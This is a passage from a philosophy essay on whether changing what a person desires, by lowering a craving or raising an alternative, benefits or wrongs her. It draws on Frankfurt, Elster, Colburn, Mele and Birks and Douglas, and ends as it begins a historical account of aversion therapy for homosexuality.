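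Turning Barry's idea into a theory of welfare is difficult too. Suppose a hypnotist makes Nora want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval poem. Barry's idea implies that giving her the desire doesn't benefit her. But once she has it, owning the book is good for her. And a friend who learns of the plan but can't stop the hypnotist does her a favour by ordering the book in advance. So the theory has to count the desire when the friend acts but not when the hypnotist does.

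Excluding desires with the wrong kind of cause doesn't achieve this, because the book would then do Nora no good even after the hypnosis. It also abandons Barry's idea, since it implies that she should acquire as many satisfied desires as possible, so long as they have respectable causes. Excluding future desires would explain why the hypnotist does her no favour, but it would also imply that the friend does her no favour, and that saving money doesn't benefit someone who will want the money later but doesn't care about it now.

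According to *actualism*, how good any possible outcome is for a person depends on the desires she actually has. If the hypnotist gives Nora the desire and then the book, she benefits from getting the book, but she would have benefited just as much from getting it without the hypnosis. This is because her actual desire sets the standard even for the outcome in which she lacks it. Giving her the desire therefore adds no benefit, as Barry wanted. The drawback is that the book would have been good for her even if she hadn't wanted it. A person could even count as well off in a life that frustrated all the desires she would have in it, provided that the life matched the desires she actually has.

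The standard could instead be the desires Nora would approve of if she were fully informed and thought carefully. If only the present Nora's informed approval counts, this has the same problems as excluding future desires. If the future Nora's approval counts too, she may well approve of the new desire, because she will have it by then.

A more elaborate proposal makes welfare relative to whoever is evaluating it. A desire counts from everyone's standpoint except that of someone who is deciding whether it will exist. This gives the right answers about the hypnotist and the friend, but it means that two people who agree on every fact about Nora's life could correctly disagree about how well it goes. Suppose her husband could secretly give her a love of sober evenings. He could not regard the change as a benefit to her, because the new desire would not count from his standpoint. She would have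 to regard it as a benefit, because she has no control over whether she gets the desire. That is an odd result for a view whose appeal is that it respects people's autonomy.

Dorsey avoids these problems by applying the restriction to reasons and not to the theory of welfare. It isn't strange to say that the hypnotist has no reason to create a desire but would have a reason to satisfy it afterwards. But it is hard to explain why he would have no reason to create it if doing so would make Nora better off. Dorsey gives the example of someone who could pursue Olympic ambitions with mixed success, or take a pill and want only to be competent at shuffleboard. He says settling for shuffleboard would be a terrible tragedy. That sounds right, but a tragedy is presumably bad for the person it happens to. The example thus makes it less plausible that the pill leaves him better off, which Dorsey needs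 to be true to separate prudence from welfare.

### Arneson's pill

Dorsey adapted the shuffleboard case from one by Richard Arneson, who imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would immediately remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. In a more respectable version, he would leave everybody and live modestly while reading about science. Suppose his life would be happy and fulfilling without the pill and even happier with it, and that he would have no illusions about what he had given up.

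According to *preference-affecting views*, the pill could still be worse for Arneson if he would prefer not to take it. Such views extend Barry's neutrality to attitudes in general, including likings and attachments. They can condemn the pill only if they count the frustration of his old attachments as a loss that his new enthusiasm, however strong, cannot make up for. One argument for these views appeals to the Platinum Rule, that we should treat people as they would have us treat them. If we forced the pill on Arneson, we would be going against his wishes at the time, though he would be grateful afterwards. If we left him alone, the grateful Arneson would never exist, so we would not be neglecting anybody's wishes.

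This differs from ignoring what a person will want later. Someone who discounts her future desires can be wrong about what is good for her, because she will have those desires whatever she does now. Arneson, by contrast, would have his new desires only if he took the pill.

The rule is harder to apply when a person's desires are already about to change. If we go by what he wants now, we ignore desires he will naturally come to have. We could instead go by what he would want over his life if we did nothing, but this gives a strange result when Arneson is about to swallow the pill because he thinks it is a sweet. If we do nothing, he will spend most of his life glad he took it, so the rule seems to imply that we shouldn't warn him. Actualism might avoid this by using whatever desires he actually ends up with, but then we could justify either choice once we had made it, which is what Dorsey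 wanted to rule out.

A compromise would allow a change only if the gain in welfare were large enough. This fits the common reaction that Arneson shouldn't abandon Sam for a slightly happier life but might be justified in doing so to escape a miserable one. Someone still has to say how large the gain must be. Also, a miserable man probably already wants to stop being miserable, so his existing desires may be enough to justify the change.

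### What Nora wants now

By Nora's existing desires, drinking counts 8 and a sober evening counts 5, so she loses 3 if anything makes her stay sober. Raising her desire for a sober evening to 9 doesn't reduce that loss, because the extra 4 isn't part of her existing desires. Lowering her desire to drink doesn't reduce it either, because her existing desire to drink still counts 8. When only the resulting satisfied desires counted, she gained 1 from the raising and lost 3 from the lowering. On this view, she loses 3 either way.

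That is hard to accept, because most people would think it matters a great deal to Nora whether she ends up delighted with her evenings or merely put off wine. On the existing-desires view, her delight counts only to the extent that she already wants to be delighted.

Her case is not unusual. Forrester argues in *The Desire Machine* that judging changes in desire by the earlier desire would condemn almost all of them. A person who stops wanting something also stops trying to get it, so they are less likely to get it. By that standard, losing a desire is nearly always a bad idea, and none of us should have given up what we wanted as children.

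Dorsey can avoid part of this objection because he counts later desires that don't depend on the choice. Nora will dislike headaches on Saturday and want a working liver at sixty, whatever happens to her taste for wine. If staying sober would serve those desires by more than 3, a change that kept her sober would be good for her. But it would be equally good whether it raised the value of the sober evening or lowered the value of drinking.

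So far, the desire to drink has counted at its full 8 even after Nora has lost it. But the desire may be conditional on her still having it, as many desires are. Yu takes the idea of conditional desires from Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, and gives the example of wanting to watch a film tonight. If you no longer feel like it when the evening comes, the desire lapses, and staying in neither satisfies nor frustrates it.

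Nora's desire for wine on Friday seems to be like this, since she wants to drink it only if she still likes wine then. The results below follow if satisfying a desire counts for her, frustrating one counts against her, and newly created desires don't count.

| | Satisfied | Frustrated if lost desires still count | Balance | Frustrated if lost desires lapse | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
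| Raising the desire for sobriety by 4 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 8 | −3 |
| Lowering the desire to drink by 4 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Removing the desire to drink | 5 | 8 | −3 | 0 | 5 |

If lost desires lapse, lowering is better for Nora than raising. Raising leaves her whole craving in place and frustrates it every night, and the extra strength it gives to a desire doesn't count in her favor. If lowering leaves her with a desire to drink of strength *x*, her balance is 5 − *x*, which is more than the 3 she gets with no change if *x* is below 2. So lowering is good for her if it removes most of the craving, but it leaves her worse off than before if it removes too little.

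The result depends on counting frustration. If only satisfied desires count, raising and lowering each still leave her 3 worse off, because a lapsed desire contributes nothing. The rule also doesn't favour sobriety for its own sake. Removing Nora's desire for sober evenings would leave her with 8 satisfied and nothing frustrated, which is better than any outcome in the table.

The same rule helps with the man who wants to be taller. It gives him a reason to lose that wish, since losing it would end a frustration, but no reason to become fond of his present height. The rule is also compatible with Dorsey's verdict about Faith. If she took the pill, her desire to be an astronaut might lapse instead of being frustrated, but she would still miss out on the satisfaction of becoming one, and her new desire to be a pilot would not make up for that. Dorsey would probably resist the rule for important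 desires, since he thinks desires a person has lost can still give her reasons.

### Desires about keeping desires

Yu thinks that Faith should become an astronaut but sees no need to restrict which desires count. He argues that the usual description of Faith leaves out some of her desires. He calls these *hidden desires* because a reader can easily overlook them. Someone can have such a desire without thinking about it, as long as she is disposed to act on it or to feel attracted to its object.

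Faith probably wants to keep the desires that are central to who she is. Someone can want crisps without wanting to go on wanting them, but a lifelong Boston Red Sox fan usually wants to go on caring whether the team wins, and would be unhappy at the thought of losing interest.

She probably also doesn't want anyone to alter her mind artificially. Yu observes that people don't worry if they come to like classical music because their friends play it, but would worry if a drug made them like it. She probably wants a meaningful life too. Yu adopts Antti Kauppinen's account, on which a life is meaningful if it is fitting for the person to be proud of it and for others to admire it. Working for years to become an astronaut and succeeding would be more meaningful on this account than giving up before the last test for no apparent reason.

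Yu supposes that Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep that desire has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut would satisfy both, for a total of 8. Taking the pill would satisfy a new desire to be a pilot, also of strength 5, but frustrate her desire to keep the old one, for a total of 2. So the ordinary theory, which counts new desires fully, already implies that she should take the tests.

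A critic could suppose that the pill also gave Faith a desire of strength 3 to have got rid of her old ambition. The pill would then score 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. If the new desire had a strength of 6, the options would tie at 8, and Yu accepts that prudence would then be neutral. He suggests that Faith might still have a reason of self-respect to honour her commitments. His concession about prudence matters because a pill that can rewrite an ambition could presumably also create a desire of strength 6, or a stronger one that would raise the pill's score above 8.

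Yu thinks that if Faith had no hidden desires, she should be neutral, just as it doesn't matter whether a small child gets the chocolate ice cream she wants or comes to want vanilla just as much and gets that. This seems right about the child. It is less clear that Faith's case would feel the same, even without hidden desires, but Yu reasonably explains that people find it hard to imagine an ambitious adult who doesn't mind what happens to her ambitions.

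Hidden desires can count for or against lowering. Nora's taste for wine is probably more like a taste for crisps than like supporting the Red Sox, so she may not want to keep it and may want to be rid of it. But she may object to a drug that changes what she likes, and she might be prouder of quitting drinking by her own efforts.

Suppose her desire to be rid of the craving has a strength of 4, and her desire that nobody alter her mind with a drug has a strength of 3. If nothing changes, her evenings score 8 − 5 − 4 + 3 = 2. If she takes a drug that removes the craving, they score 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. A £50 forfeit would keep her sober without altering her mind, but she would still have the whole craving, and her evenings would score 5 − 8 − 4 + 3 = −4. The drug is best on these numbers. If the strengths of the two desires were swapped, taking the drug and leaving her alone would tie at 4.

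In Yu's theory, a desire about one's own desires is added to the sum like any other, so stronger desires can outweigh it. If the strength of Nora's desire for wine were 20 instead of 8, leaving her alone would score 14 and the drug would still score 6, even though she would want to be rid of the craving as much as before.

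## The view that the person's own endorsement decides

In Yu's theory, Nora's wish to be rid of her craving is one of the desires to be added up, so a strong enough craving can outweigh it. On another view, the wish decides the matter however strong the craving is. On this view, a change in what Nora wants respects her if it brings her wants into line with what she cares about on reflection, even if it makes her evenings worse.

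### The unwilling addict

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). An addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. He hates his addiction, so he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, a desire about which of one's desires to act on. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he can say that he took it against his will, even though he wanted it.

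Frankfurt compares the unwilling addict with two others who have the same craving. One, whom he calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. The other is a willing addict, who would try to renew his craving if it faded. A treatment that ended the craving might affect all three addicts' comfort equally, but it would respect the unwilling addict's wishes and go against the willing one's. The wanton has no view of his own, so anyone deciding for him would have to consider something else, such as his welfare.

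Wanting not to act on a desire is different from wanting not to have it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. Similarly, Nora might not mind liking wine as long as it never determines how she spends her evening. A £50 forfeit would then give her what she wants, and making her disgusted by wine would go further than she asked. The forfeit would not be enough if she hated the longing itself.

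The economist Amartya Sen's distinction between *well-being* and *agency* helps explain why someone might endorse a loss. A person succeeds as an agent to the extent that she achieves what she values, whether or not her own life goes better. Someone who worked for her country's independence succeeds in this sense if the country becomes independent, even if she gets nothing out of it. Suppose Nora wants to be sober mainly so that her daughter can rely on her. Lowering reduces the value of her evening from 8 to 5, and she accepts the loss for her daughter's sake.

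It is more natural to say that Nora gives something up than that she loses nothing. A desire theorist might disagree, because Nora gets something she wants very much. But if getting what one wants always counted as a gain, nobody could willingly sacrifice her own interests for someone else.

So the endorsement view can accept that lowering one of two numbers never raises the higher one, because Nora can rank the evenings by what she values and get the opposite order from the one her craving gives. She needs help only because she acts on the craving.

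### When nothing better is available

Suppose that, all things considered, Nora rates going on as she is at 2, becoming sober by lowering at 6 and becoming sober by raising at 10. If a clinic asks whether she would like to feel disgust at wine, she may say yes and mean only that it would be better than going on as she is. Her answer supports lowering if it is the only change available, but not if the clinic could just as easily help her to enjoy sober evenings. Similarly, a patient who agrees to lose a leg because she thinks nothing else will save her life has not agreed to lose it if antibiotics would work.

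When Nora acts on herself, she has no duty to look for a way to make the other option better before she makes one worse, since she is free to settle for less than the best. A doctor who relies on her agreement does have this duty, because Nora may have compared only two options when there were three. But the doctor can't search forever, because Nora goes on drinking in the meantime.

Let the 2, the 6 and the 10 be values per month over five years, and suppose that lowering is permanent and would make raising impossible later. Searching for one month before lowering costs 6 − 2 = 4. If the search succeeds, she gains 10 − 6 = 4 in each of the other 59 months, or 236 in total. A search with a probability *p* of success is therefore worth it if

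236p > 4,

which means that *p* has to be more than 1 in 59. On these numbers, even a small chance of finding something better justifies a short delay. If Nora could reverse the lowering, there might be no need for a delay at all. She could take an aversive drug now and stop if someone found a way to make her enjoy sobriety. A permanent disgust therefore calls for a more thorough search than a drug she can give up.

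Raising might also be possible but expensive, say £10,000 for a year of therapy. If Nora has to pay, the price is part of the option. She might rate raising at 10 if it is free but only 5 if it uses up her savings. Lowering, at 6, would then really be her first choice.

The case is different if a public clinic could pay for the therapy but offers Nora only the aversive drug, because the clinic itself has then made raising unavailable to her. Her agreement shows that she prefers the drug to nothing, but it doesn't justify the clinic's decision to offer nothing else. The clinic may have a good reason, such as that the money for her therapy would treat twenty other people. But that is a reason of fairness, and Nora can take the drug without accepting it.

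### The fox and the grapes

Nora might even come to believe that nausea is the right treatment for someone like her, because nobody has ever offered her a gentler one. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982) raises this kind of problem for any theory that judges what people get by what they want. Once the fox has decided the grapes are sour, he loses nothing, by his own preferences, if someone keeps them from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so it is hard to use his preferences to justify keeping them from him.

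Elster developed the argument in *Sour Grapes* (1983). According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thinks adaptive preferences form as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. He contrasts this with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately shapes her wants to fit what is possible. He does not think character planning threatens her autonomy in the same way.

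Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, reports Elster's observation that unconscious adaptation usually downgrades what is out of reach, while character planning upgrades what is within reach. This difference would count against lowering if the direction of a change determined whether it was respectable. But Colburn takes Elster to be describing how the two usually work, not defining them, and criticises other writers for treating the description as a definition.

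There are clear exceptions in both directions. A woman who never manages to leave her home town may slowly become convinced, without noticing why, that it is the finest place in the country. Stoics and Buddhists, on the other hand, deliberately try to want less. So a deliberate downgrade isn't suspect just because it is a downgrade. In one of the mottoes at the head of Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he hadn't deceived himself about the grapes. Unlike the fox, Nora can lose her taste for wine without forming any false belief about it.

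Nora also differs from the fox because the wine is within her reach. The fox gives up nothing he could have had and is spared some frustration. Nora gives up evenings worth 8 that she could have gone on having, though not together with the life she wants with her daughter. Elster's defence of fitting one's wants to what is possible therefore applies to her only in part, and the rest of the justification has to come from how much she values that life.

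Colburn mentions another of Elster's contrasts, which is a more serious warning for lowering. Adaptation tends to change preferences more than the situation requires, while planning can fit them to it exactly. Nora needs her preference for drinking to fall from 8 to just below 5. Conditioned disgust is hard to control precisely and might lower it to −10, and then she couldn't sit in a pub with her friends. She may have endorsed only the smaller change.

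### Is it suspect to downgrade something on purpose?

Colburn finds three ways Elster might separate adaptation from planning, and he thinks all of them fail. Elster calls adaptation purely causal, but planning presumably has causes too. Elster also says that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but so do hunger and tiredness, which don't threaten anyone's autonomy. Finally, Elster says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences, his term for higher-order preferences, shape planned ones. Colburn replies with the example of someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. She is clearly planning, although an ordinary desire for food motivates her plan.

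In *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* (1992), Luc Bovens instead distinguishes the two by their results, arguing that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes do not. As Colburn explains it, the fox changes his preference about the grapes without reconsidering what makes fruit desirable, so he rejects sweet, ripe grapes even though he still likes fruit with those qualities. A planner can also revise the reasons behind her ranking.

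A conditioned disgust seems to do badly on this test even if Nora arranged it herself. She would find wine revolting, but conditioning would not change her reasons for having liked it, such as the company and the way it marked the end of a working day. Yet she already ranked sobriety higher on reflection, so the disgust also makes her more coherent in one way. Whether she passes depends on which of her attitudes have to agree. Colburn doesn't adopt Bovens's test. He follows the philosopher David Zimmerman, who objects that it focuses on the content of the preferences and so overlooks some kinds of adaptation.

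Donald Bruckner uses the idea of a *reflectively endorsed* change of preference, which Zinke mentions, to defend many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes. He argues that such a preference can be perfectly rational and worth pursuing if the person thinks about it and approves of it. This would allow unconscious downgrades as well as deliberate ones, but much depends on what counts as reflection. People can endorse almost anything if a moment's thought is enough, and nobody will qualify if they need full information about every alternative.

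Deliberate downgrades can still go wrong. Colburn reports Zimmerman's worry that Elster can't distinguish character planning from *self-abnegation*, in which a person consciously gets rid of desires because her options are so limited that having them makes her miserable. Beth, the prisoner who could take a pill to stop wanting her freedom, would be an example. Zimmerman's own paper, *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), describes character building as guided by the person's own values. That description fits Nora, who would be giving up something she would rather not want for the sake of something she values, but not Beth, who would be giving up something she values because it is hard to get. But if the clinic could have helped Nora enjoy sobriety and wouldn't, she too would be making the best of limits that someone else had set.

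### Before the change, after it, or both

Changing what Nora likes can also change what she approves of, so it matters whether she approves before or after. Relying on her approval beforehand rules out secretly drugging her and treats her as in charge of what happens to her. But people can endorse something without understanding it. Suppose Nora reads a leaflet, thinks carefully and asks for a treatment that will make wine disgust her. A year later the smell of wine makes her retch at her sister's table and in church, and she wishes she had never had the treatment. Her approval may have justified the treatment, but it doesn't show that the result fits what she cares about.

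If we go by what she thinks afterwards, we take account of what she has found out, but she might approve only because she has got used to the change. Elster discusses a case of Sen's about a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city. If he moves and comes to prefer it, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have resigned himself to it. Elster suggests imagining that he goes back to the country. He would still prefer the city if he had learned something, but the preference would fade if he had only resigned himself. Elster acknowledges that the test isn't conclusive, because preferences that come from addiction can also be irreversible.

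The test could be applied to an aversive drug. Nora's approval of sobriety was probably resignation if it fades soon after she stops taking the drug, and probably wasn't if it lasts once she can enjoy wine again. If her disgust were permanent, there would be no way to find out. Elster would give more weight to the preferences of people who know both options, but he adds that a policy of making everyone try everything would leave people better informed but with less character.

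Going by her later approval also allows her husband to drug her secretly, as long as she ends up grateful.

Requiring approval both before and after the change rules out the secret drug and the regretted treatment, but it is sometimes too strict. A man may be so depressed that he refuses a treatment he would later be very glad to have had. The requirement forbids treating him even if his refusal comes entirely from the depression.

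The view can also be too lenient. Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has been brought up to believe that she should obey her husband. She strongly dislikes washing the dishes and wants to be rid of such disobedient feelings. The example would become a case of lowering if she could take a pill that made her anxious whenever she sat down with the washing-up undone. She would welcome the pill beforehand and be satisfied with it afterwards. Like Nora, she has a higher-order preference that condemns an ordinary one, but many people would side with her dislike of the dishes. Friedman argues that a person can sometimes be more autonomous if she acts on her lower-order preference and tries to revise the higher-order one.

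### Where the endorsement came from

Zinke's machine, which can remove people's objections to tampering before it changes anything else, raises a more general version of the problem. Even an endless hierarchy of such objections wouldn't stop it, because it could change them all at once. The only obstacle would be a preference that refers to itself, such as the preference that nobody interfere with this very preference, because changing it would violate it. Zinke replies that enough satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh that one violation.

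The same manoeuvre would defeat a test of endorsement. Nora's husband could first make her want to be disgusted by wine and then make her disgusted by it. She would approve of the disgust both before and after she got it. A test that rules this out has to take into account how she came to approve. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and accept or change them in the light of higher-order ones. He added a requirement of *procedural independence* to exclude influences such as hypnosis and manipulation, but admitted that he had no general account of which influences to exclude.

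In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argued that, roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on the process without self-deception or anything else that stops her from thinking about it properly. The husband's plan fails this test if Nora would have resisted on seeing what he was doing. The result is less clear if his first step changes her so thoroughly that she wouldn't mind even after seeing it, but leaves her as thoughtful as before.

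Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) deals with that possibility more directly. Mele imagines two philosophers who are equally devoted to their work. One became devoted over many years through her own choices. The other was easy-going until brainwashers secretly gave her the same values. Both reflect equally well and would endorse their devotion if asked. Mele concludes that a person's present psychology cannot be enough to make her values autonomous, because the two women now have the same psychology.

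Mele asks whether the change *bypassed* the person's capacity to assess and control her own attitudes. If it did, and she can't shed the resulting value, that value isn't autonomous unless she arranged the bypassing herself or already had values of her own that supported it. The exceptions matter for lowering, because conditioning Nora with nausea clearly bypasses her judgement rather than persuading her. But if she asked for the conditioning because of values she already had, it isn't the kind of bypassing Mele objects to. Colburn makes a similar point in a note about someone who can't change herself openly and so asks an expert in secret persuasion to do it. She knows she has decided to have the techniques used on her, even though the techniques themselves are hidden from her.

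Colburn's own account of independence concerns what explains a person's preferences. He holds that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and that *covert* influences undermine it. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she doesn't know that it does. His example is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream and suppose they want it for its taste. If they learned about the frames, they would have to find other reasons for the desire or disown it. If the desire persisted after they disowned it, it would be an unwanted craving.

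The fox's preference is covert in this sense, because he couldn't go on citing the grapes' sourness if he knew that he believed they were sour only because he couldn't reach them. Colburn suggests that the wife in Friedman's example might want to be obedient because her society offers so little to independent women, which would make her higher-order preference a case of sour grapes too.

The husband who secretly drugs Nora's wine is a hard case for Colburn. Her conditioned nausea could persist after she found out, and the drug would still explain why wine made her sick. So the influence is hidden but perhaps not *necessarily* hidden. Colburn can still object to the husband, since Colburn says only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, not that it is sufficient. The verdict is clearer on Mele's account, because the husband bypassed Nora's judgement and she had no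 part in arranging the drugging.

Historical accounts are hard to apply. Everyone's first values come from an upbringing they were too young to assess, and no clinic can trace Nora's wish to be sober back to her childhood. But a clinic can find out whether her husband has threatened to leave her if she refuses the treatment, and whether she still wants the treatment once she knows how it works. These checks would reveal many cases of pressure and trickery, though probably not that of Friedman's wife.

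### People who have not made up their minds

All of this assumes that Nora has a considered view. She might value both the warmth of drinking with her friends and a clear head for her daughter in the morning, without having settled how much of one she would give up for the other. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli call a person's preferences *complete* if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They doubt that people have complete preferences even about the films on a streaming service.

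On Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Sarah Raskoff uses an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang to explain how to tell such a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher would choose law if it came with a slightly higher salary. If she still prefers neither, her preferences are incomplete. Nora could try the same test by imagining a slightly better dinner on her sober evenings. If she still has no preference, she isn't indifferent, and she has no endorsement to give or withhold.

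Raskoff writes about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents options, such as putting healthy food where people in a cafeteria will see it first. She argues that nudges can interfere with *formative autonomy*, which people exercise when they settle an open question about what to value or who to be. Someone nudged into law may *drift*, and become a lawyer without ever deciding to be one. Or she may *adapt*, and come to prefer being a lawyer merely because she is one. Raskoff thinks adapting is arguably worse, because the nudger has then imposed a preference on the person. Adapting in this way is also an example of unconscious adaptation that makes a person value what she has more highly.

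Lowering can do the same thing more forcefully. If Nora's husband makes wine taste bad to her while she is undecided, she will stop drinking, and in a few years she may think of herself as someone who never much cared for it. He hasn't gone against her considered view, because she didn't have one, and her later approval comes from what he did. Raskoff's account explains why she could still have a complaint, but she would have the same complaint if he had secretly made her love sober evenings. The objection is therefore to his settling the question for her, whether by lowering or by raising.

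If she is left alone, another year of drinking may settle the question by habit, without her deciding it. It would be better to ask her to decide, and she might do so when choosing whether to take an aversive drug. Raskoff leaves open how anyone can settle such a question rationally when their existing values don't favour either answer.

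## The view that creating an aversion wrongs a person even when it helps

Nora could object to being secretly drugged even if she had long wanted to be sober and her life went better once wine disgusted her. A surgeon who removes a patient's appendix after she has refused the operation wrongs her, even if he saves her life, because she has the right to decide what happens to her body. On a fourth view of lowering, people have a similar right over their own minds. Anyone who creates an aversion in a person without her permission violates that right, and a good result doesn't make up for it. But she can waive the right, as patients do when they sign a consent form, so on this view Nora may choose to take an aversive drug.

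### Pouring away the tea

Birks and Douglas (2017), in *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire*, compare two ways of stopping a man called Andrew from drinking a cup of tea. Beata, who thinks caffeine is bad for him, could tip the tea into a plant pot while he isn't looking. Or she could spray a chemical into the air that removes his desire for the tea as he lifts the cup. Andrew knows what the spray did, so Beata isn't deceiving him. He misses his tea either way, but Birks and Douglas expect many people to think the spray is worse in some respect.

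Their *Internal-External Principle* generalises this reaction. They suggest that it is in one respect more wrong to stop someone from getting what he desires by altering the desire than by altering his surroundings. They mean *pro tanto* wrong, that is, having a feature that makes the act wrong unless something else defeats it. The principle doesn't imply that altering a desire is always worse overall. Removing Andrew's desire for one cup of tea might well be less bad than locking him out of his kitchen for a year.

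One argument for the principle is an analogy with the body. Pinning a man to the floor is usually less objectionable than operating on him without his consent, apparently because surgery is more invasive. The principle would also explain why people commonly think that forcing mind-altering drugs on offenders is worse than imprisoning them, that nudging people away from something can be worse than banning it, and that hypnosis and subliminal advertising are worse than obstructing people from outside.

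As stated, though, the principle applies to too many cases. If Betty truthfully tells Andy that tea is bad for his health and he stops wanting it, she has altered his desire, but this is no worse than pouring his tea away. Birks and Douglas consider limiting the principle to changes that don't work through the senses, but then it wouldn't cover a hypnotist who swings a watch in front of Andrew. Limiting it to changes he can't resist doesn't help either, because a good argument may be just as hard to resist. They think it is best to limit the principle to changes that don't engage the person in autonomous thought. Pouring away the tea interferes only with what Andrew does, whereas the spray also interferes with how he forms his desires.

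Birks and Douglas then tentatively weaken the principle further, suggesting that altering a desire is especially wrong only if the desire is not bad all things considered. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it for something worthwhile. Reading *War and Peace* by choice may be better than reading it at gunpoint, but torturing a kitten by choice is no better than doing so at gunpoint. If the same is true of thought, autonomously maintaining a desire to torture kittens has no value.

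This matters a lot for lowering. Birks and Douglas think that desires to smoke or eat fatty food are often bad all things considered, because the damage to health outweighs the pleasure. If the same is true of Nora's desire for wine, her husband would do nothing worse by spraying the desire away than by emptying the bottle into the sink. They admit that people may misjudge which desires are bad. They also allow that there might be a right against interference with any thought, whatever its worth, but they know of no plausible explanation for such a right.

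The comparison with surgery gives some reason to think there is such a right. A surgeon may not operate on a smoker's lungs against her will just because she is using them badly. If people's rights over their bodies don't depend on using them well, it isn't obvious why their rights over their minds should.

### Adding a disgust or a delight

Strictly speaking, the principle doesn't cover most ways of creating an aversion. Birks and Douglas count a desire as altered if its object or strength changes or if it disappears. They set aside cases in which someone introduces a new desire, strengthens a competing one or changes the person's body. A new disgust at wine could leave Nora's old desire for it in place, and a drug that made her love sober evenings would strengthen a competing desire. But their explanation of why the spray is wrong, that it interferes with autonomous thought, seems to apply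 to both cases.

We can test whether lowering is itself the problem by comparing it with secret raising. Suppose Nora's husband does one of the following without telling her.

| | Lowering the drinking | Raising the sober evening |
|---|---|---|
| Changing her surroundings | He waters down her wine | He learns to cook better dinners |
| Changing her mind | He gives her a drug that makes wine disgust her | He gives her a drug that makes her love sober evenings |

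Cooking better dinners is a kindness, and he doesn't owe her an explanation for it. Watering down her wine is at least a minor wrong, because it spoils something of hers. So when he changes only her surroundings, he needs a justification for making an option worse that he doesn't need for making one better.

But both drugs wrong her, whether or not she has made up her mind about drinking, because with either one he decides what she will like without asking her or giving her a reason. The intrusion is the same, but the drug that causes disgust seems to do more harm. It leaves her with an evening worth 5 instead of 9, and it takes away something to fall back on. At a dreary party, she could still enjoy the wine if she had been made to love sober evenings, but not if she had been put off wine.

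The comparison helps identify what makes other cases wrong. If the wrong is making an option worse for someone, secretly improving the alternative instead should avoid it. If the wrong is bypassing her reasoning, secretly making her like the alternative should also be wrong, but honest persuasion should be fine. If the wrong is the aim of changing her preferences, even honest persuasion would be objectionable.

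### Drugs for offenders

Some sex offenders take testosterone-reducing drugs, which weaken sexual desire. Giving offenders these drugs is not usually paternalism, because the main purpose is to protect other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, solely because one believes this will promote their welfare, interests or values.

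An offender may agree to take such a drug because he will otherwise stay in prison. As Birks and Douglas report, some critics say that this makes the offer coercive and his consent invalid. Most writers reply that the pressure he is under either isn't coercive or doesn't undermine his autonomy.

A terrible alternative doesn't by itself make consent invalid. A patient who agrees to chemotherapy because she would otherwise die has still consented. But her doctor didn't give her cancer, whereas the state keeps the offender in prison. It therefore matters what the state would have done if it had no drug to offer.

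Suppose an offender rates another year in prison at 1, release with the drug at 4 and release without it at 9. If he has a year of a fair sentence left to serve, offering him release with the drug raises his best option from 1 to 4. But if the parole board would otherwise have released him now, requiring the drug for release lowers his best option from 9 to 4. He would agree in both cases because the alternative is another year in prison, so his agreement doesn't show whether the board has treated him fairly.

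He may also have agreed to more than preventing him from offending requires. Birks and Douglas point out that testosterone-reducing drugs could remove a man's desire for permissible sexual relationships along with his desire to offend. A man who consents so that he can go home to his wife may lose his sexual desire for her.

Writers on both sides of the debate tend to assume that forcing drugs on an offender who refuses them is worse than imprisoning him. The weakened version of the Internal-External Principle doesn't support this assumption when the drug removes a desire to commit a serious crime, since that desire is bad all things considered. Birks and Douglas conclude that people who object to forced drugs in such cases need a different explanation or should change their minds. The right described above would be one explanation, but it wouldn't show that forcing a drug on him is worse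 overall than imprisoning him for twenty years, which may also change his desires.

Suppose a prison secretly put something in the food that made inmates delight in honest work. They would lose no pleasure, but they could object to the intrusion just as strongly. They would have no such objection to a chaplain who persuaded them to give up crime, or to learning a trade, even though that would also make honest work more attractive. So the special objection to forced drugs seems to be that they bypass reasoning. The lost pleasures are a further harm, and there is nothing wrong with the aim.

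### Aversion therapy for homosexuality

From the 1950s to the 1970s, some doctors and psychologists tried to make gay men averse to other men. They showed patients pictures of men while giving them electric shocks or a drug that caused nausea. In Manchester, Malcolm MacCulloch and Philip Feldman let the patient avoid a shock by switching the picture off, and sometimes replaced it with a picture of a woman so he would associate her with relief. They reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1967 that more than half of their 43 patients had improved, but they had no untreated comparison group and relied heavily on what patients told them.

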